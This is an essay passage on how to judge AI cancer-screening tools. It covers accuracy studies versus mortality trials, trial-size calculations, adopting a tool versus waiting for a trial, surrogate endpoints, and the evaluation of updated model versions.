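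The second and third tests have the same sensitivity, so an accuracy study could not show which saves more lives. The fourth has the same sensitivity as the old test but prevents fewer deaths. Researchers therefore have to check that the two tests find the same cases, as well as comparing their sensitivity. They can reduce the problem by defining the target condition more carefully. *Target practice* (Lord, Staub and colleagues, 2011) discusses how to do this. If the target were "cancer that causes symptoms within five years" instead of "cancer", most of the harmless tumours would no longer count as successes.

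Under this argument, a claim of superhuman detection usually requires a trial. The additional cases are, by definition, ones that qualified experts miss in the same material, whereas past treatment trials enrolled patients whom doctors had diagnosed from symptoms or visible signs. For example, surgeons have not run trials in people whose pancreas looks normal and whose only abnormality is an AI score. The exceptions are also hard to apply, because doctors cannot establish the type of disease if they cannot find a tumour to sample.

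Accuracy is more likely to be enough for weaker claims. When an AI catches visible tumours that tired radiologists overlook, the benefit shown in earlier screening trials may well carry over, because other radiologists found similar tumours in those trials. A claim that an AI finds the same cancers as a second radiologist with less work needs even less new evidence. Accuracy is enough for more claims in software than in medicine, because a fix works equally well whoever found the flaw.

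A trial would test whether the additional cases an AI finds are the same disease and still curable. Supporters of early detection could reply that the AI finds the same disease sooner, and that treatment rarely works worse for being early. This was broadly right for CT screening for lung cancer, but in UKCTOCS, women whose ovarian cancers were found at an earlier stage benefited less than expected.

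### How large a mortality trial has to be

Suppose 1% of people at high risk of pancreatic cancer would die of it within seven years, and an AI screening programme would reduce this by a fifth, to 0.8%. In a trial with *n* people in each group, there would be on average 0.010*n* deaths from the cancer without the programme and 0.008*n* with it. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum.

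For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach the usual threshold for significance, and another 0.84 to reach it four times out of five. This gives

0.002*n* = 2.8 × √(0.018*n*), so *n* ≈ 35,000

The trial needs about 70,000 people in total, of whom 630 would die of the disease. Small changes to the assumptions can make it much larger:

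| Assumptions | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% die within seven years, reduced by 20% | 35,000 |
| The same, but only 70% accept the test, so deaths fall by 14% | 74,000 |
| People at ordinary risk, of whom 0.1% die, reduced by 20% | 353,000 |
| Analysis after three years, when 0.4% have died and the reduction is only 10% | 372,000 |

The last row shows why recruiting more people would not let researchers finish sooner. Most people who die in the first few years already had advanced cancer when the trial began, so screening could not save them. The benefit appears later, among people who, without early treatment, would have died after several years.

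If recruitment takes two years and analysis takes one, the trial in the first row lasts a decade. Real trials have been similar in size. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* describes deaths from the screened cancer as costly to measure and cites NLST, an American lung screening trial with more than 50,000 people and over seven years of follow-up.

### Whether to wait

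AI developers release new versions much faster than researchers can report interval cancers from a trial. Radiologists in the MASAI trial screened the last participants in December 2022, and by the time the researchers reported the interval cancers in 2026, the developer had a newer version of the software.

Some developers want less review before release. In October 2025 a consultancy acting for Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology AI. The exemption would have let companies with an earlier clearance add new capabilities without another application, if they studied their products after release (AuntMinnie, *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*). The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products and that prospective trials of AI devices were still relatively lacking.

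The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption for radiology AI in April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency looked at several years of successful applications for one type of detection software and found that it had put every one on hold at some point. The reasons included problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the companies already had a similar product authorised. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice a faulty product. Radiologists often need a biopsy to know whether a flag on a screening mammogram is right, and they would be even less able to notice errors when the software flags signs they cannot see.

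Waiting for a trial also does harm if the test saves lives, because people it would have saved die while the trial is under way. Norman (2026), in *Balancing tried and tested against future innovation*, writes for Cancer Research UK that thousands more people would survive at least five years if every cancer were diagnosed one stage earlier. Five-year survival is a poor measure of this benefit, because lead time alone would raise it. Such estimates also usually assume that patients diagnosed earlier would do as well as those now diagnosed at the earlier stage, which was not true in UKCTOCS.

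A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a programme would save 600 lives a year if it works, and cause 100 deaths a year through unnecessary investigation and treatment if it does not. A trial would take eight years, and a health service that adopted the programme without one would keep it for 30 years. The last row of the table describes a staged rollout, in which half the country gets the programme during the trial and the other half is the control group.

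| Net lives saved over 30 years | If it works | If it does not | Average, with a 1 in 3 chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, without a trial | 18,000 | −3,000 | 4,000 |
| Run a trial first | 13,200 | 0 | 4,400 |
| Staged rollout | 15,600 | −400 | 4,900 |

Running a trial first is better than immediate adoption if the chance of success is below about 38%. The staged rollout is the best of the three options if the chance is between about 14% and 52%. Whether to adopt immediately therefore depends on how confident one can be of success in advance. In the trials and programmes described above, CT reduced deaths from lung cancer, but chest X-rays, urine tests for neuroblastoma and the blood test in UKCTOCS did not clearly reduce deaths from the cancers they screened for. These examples are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, but they are a reason not to assume that a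 promising detector will work.

### Using stage instead of deaths

A screening trial could finish sooner if researchers counted late-stage cancers instead of deaths. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* describes two tests that regulators apply to a surrogate endpoint in treatment trials. The first is whether the surrogate predicts the outcome in individual patients. Stage passes this test easily, since people with advanced cancer are much more likely to die. The second is whether a treatment or programme's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Researchers disagree about whether stage passes this second test.

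*Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* combined 57 trials and found a correlation of 0.69 between the effect on late-stage cancer and the effect on deaths. Differences in the effect on late-stage cancer therefore account for about half of the variation in the effect on deaths (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Random error in small trials may have weakened the correlation, but it could also have strengthened it, because a group that by chance starts with more aggressive cancers will have both more late-stage disease and more deaths. The result supports using late-stage cancer as an early indication of the effect on deaths, but a health service that relied on it alone would sometimes be wrong.

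The UK National Screening Committee took a similar view in May 2026. LabMedica's *Position Statements Outline Evidence Standards for Multi-Cancer Detection Tests* (2026) reports that the committee will consider surrogate outcomes when it weighs benefits and harms, but that they cannot yet replace mortality as an outcome.

In *Position*, an August 2026 position paper, Kaul and Khurshid argue that the field of medical AI as a whole neglects what happens to patients after treatment. They compare the field to medicine before the 1990s, when doctors relied too much on expert opinion and researchers on surrogate endpoints. They also point out that developers who treat human opinions as the truth will find it hard to achieve, or even recognise, performance better than any expert's.

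Kaul and Khurshid examined the training data of about 20 medical models. Among the main types, only models trained solely on electronic health records had learned from records of treatments and their results. The language models had learned about treatment mostly from texts such as publications and guidelines.

In one of Kaul and Khurshid's examples, a patient's repeated pancreatitis stopped after doctors prescribed ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, outside its approved use. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a multiple-choice question about the case and checked the answers by a method other researchers had used to build a benchmark. Google's Gemini accepted "ineffective" as correct when it had to judge from the drug's official label, but chose "effective, with low certainty" once it also had the published case report.

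This shows that an official document can be a poor standard for judging an AI's answers. But one patient's recovery is also weak evidence, since the pancreatitis might have stopped without the drug. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to use both randomised experiments and observational records. Observational records are much more plentiful but less reliable, because doctors do not choose treatments at random. The paper makes a good case for measuring outcomes, but it mostly concerns AI that advises on treatment. It leaves open how long a health service should wait for evidence on a detector.

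### Faster designs

Researchers can make a trial much smaller by randomising only the people whose results differ. Everyone has a scan, which is read by radiologists and by the AI. If they agree on whether to flag it, the AI makes no difference to the patient's care. The researchers therefore randomise only the people whom the AI alone flagged, giving half of them further tests and the others usual care.

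In the pancreatic example, suppose the AI alone flags 10% of people, and 5% of those would die of the cancer within seven years, accounting for half of all deaths from it. Preventing a fifth of all these deaths would then mean reducing the death rate in the flagged group from 5% to 3%. Researchers would need to scan about 30,000 people and randomise about 3,000 of them, instead of following 70,000. The trial would still take just as long, because people do not die any sooner.

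ScreenTrustMRI used a similar design, which is well suited to a superhuman detection claim because it tests the additional cases directly. The main difficulty is ethical, because researchers would know that some people in the control group had a positive result but would not act on it. This is defensible only if participants have agreed to it beforehand and nobody yet knows whether acting on the result helps. The design also cannot show whether the AI changes how radiologists read other scans.

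A staged rollout avoids withholding an individual's result. The health service introduces the AI in some regions first, ideally chosen at random, and compares them with the others. LabMedica reports that the UK National Screening Committee supports phased, reversible rollouts, with criteria for continuing or withdrawing them fixed in advance, while data on deaths accumulate. But if the remaining regions get the AI after two years, no control group will be left by the time a difference in deaths could appear. Withdrawing a programme is also hard once clinics have bought the equipment and patients expect the test.

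Testing several AI systems in one trial creates another difficulty. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* described plans for a trial in England that would test five systems at 30 sites, with nearly 700,000 women. If the women were divided equally among the systems, each would be tested with about 140,000, including its controls. The trial could then provide much stronger evidence about AI reading in general than about any one product.

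The quickest way to test a new detector is to run it on stored scans or blood from a finished trial and compare its flags with deaths that have already happened. Researchers can also check the condition set by Lord, Irwig and Simes by counting how many of the flagged people had cancers that doctors found and treated in the original trial. But they cannot learn from stored samples whether treating the additional cases would have helped, because nobody treated them at the time.

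### Carrying results over to a new version

No regulator has fully solved the problem of models that change over time. In slides on multi-cancer blood tests, the UK National Screening Committee (2025) listed as an open question how to evaluate changes to the algorithms that predict where a cancer is. The FDA's partial answer is a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without a new application. The tests in such a plan would normally measure accuracy, so the plan does not show that patients benefit.

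Repeated testing also introduces error, because developers who test every version on the same cases gradually fit the software to those cases. For a retrained model, the FDA therefore encourages new test cases and discourages repeated use of old ones. If a company reuses cases, the FDA recommends drawing them at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each one is used, and keeping them from the developers. The company should also report results separately for old and new cases, because a version that does better only on the old ones has probably been fitted to them.

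Small losses can also add up across updates. If each update is allowed to find up to 2% fewer cancers than the previous version, the tenth could find 18% fewer than the version tested in the original trial, even though every update passed its test. Evaluators should therefore compare each new version with the one from the trial, not with the previous version.

By the argument about accuracy, a trial's result should apply to a new version of an AI to the extent that it flags the same cancers as the trial version without flagging more healthy people. Suppose a trial showed that acting on an AI's flags saved lives, and the AI found 300 cancers. Researchers then run a new version on the stored scans, with the threshold fixed beforehand. If it flags 295 of the 300 cancers and no more healthy people than before, the trial's result should apply almost completely. If it also flags 200 people whom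 both the trial version and the radiologists had passed as normal, the trial provides no evidence that treating them helps. A health service could start using the new version for cases like the 295 and randomise follow-up for people like the 200.
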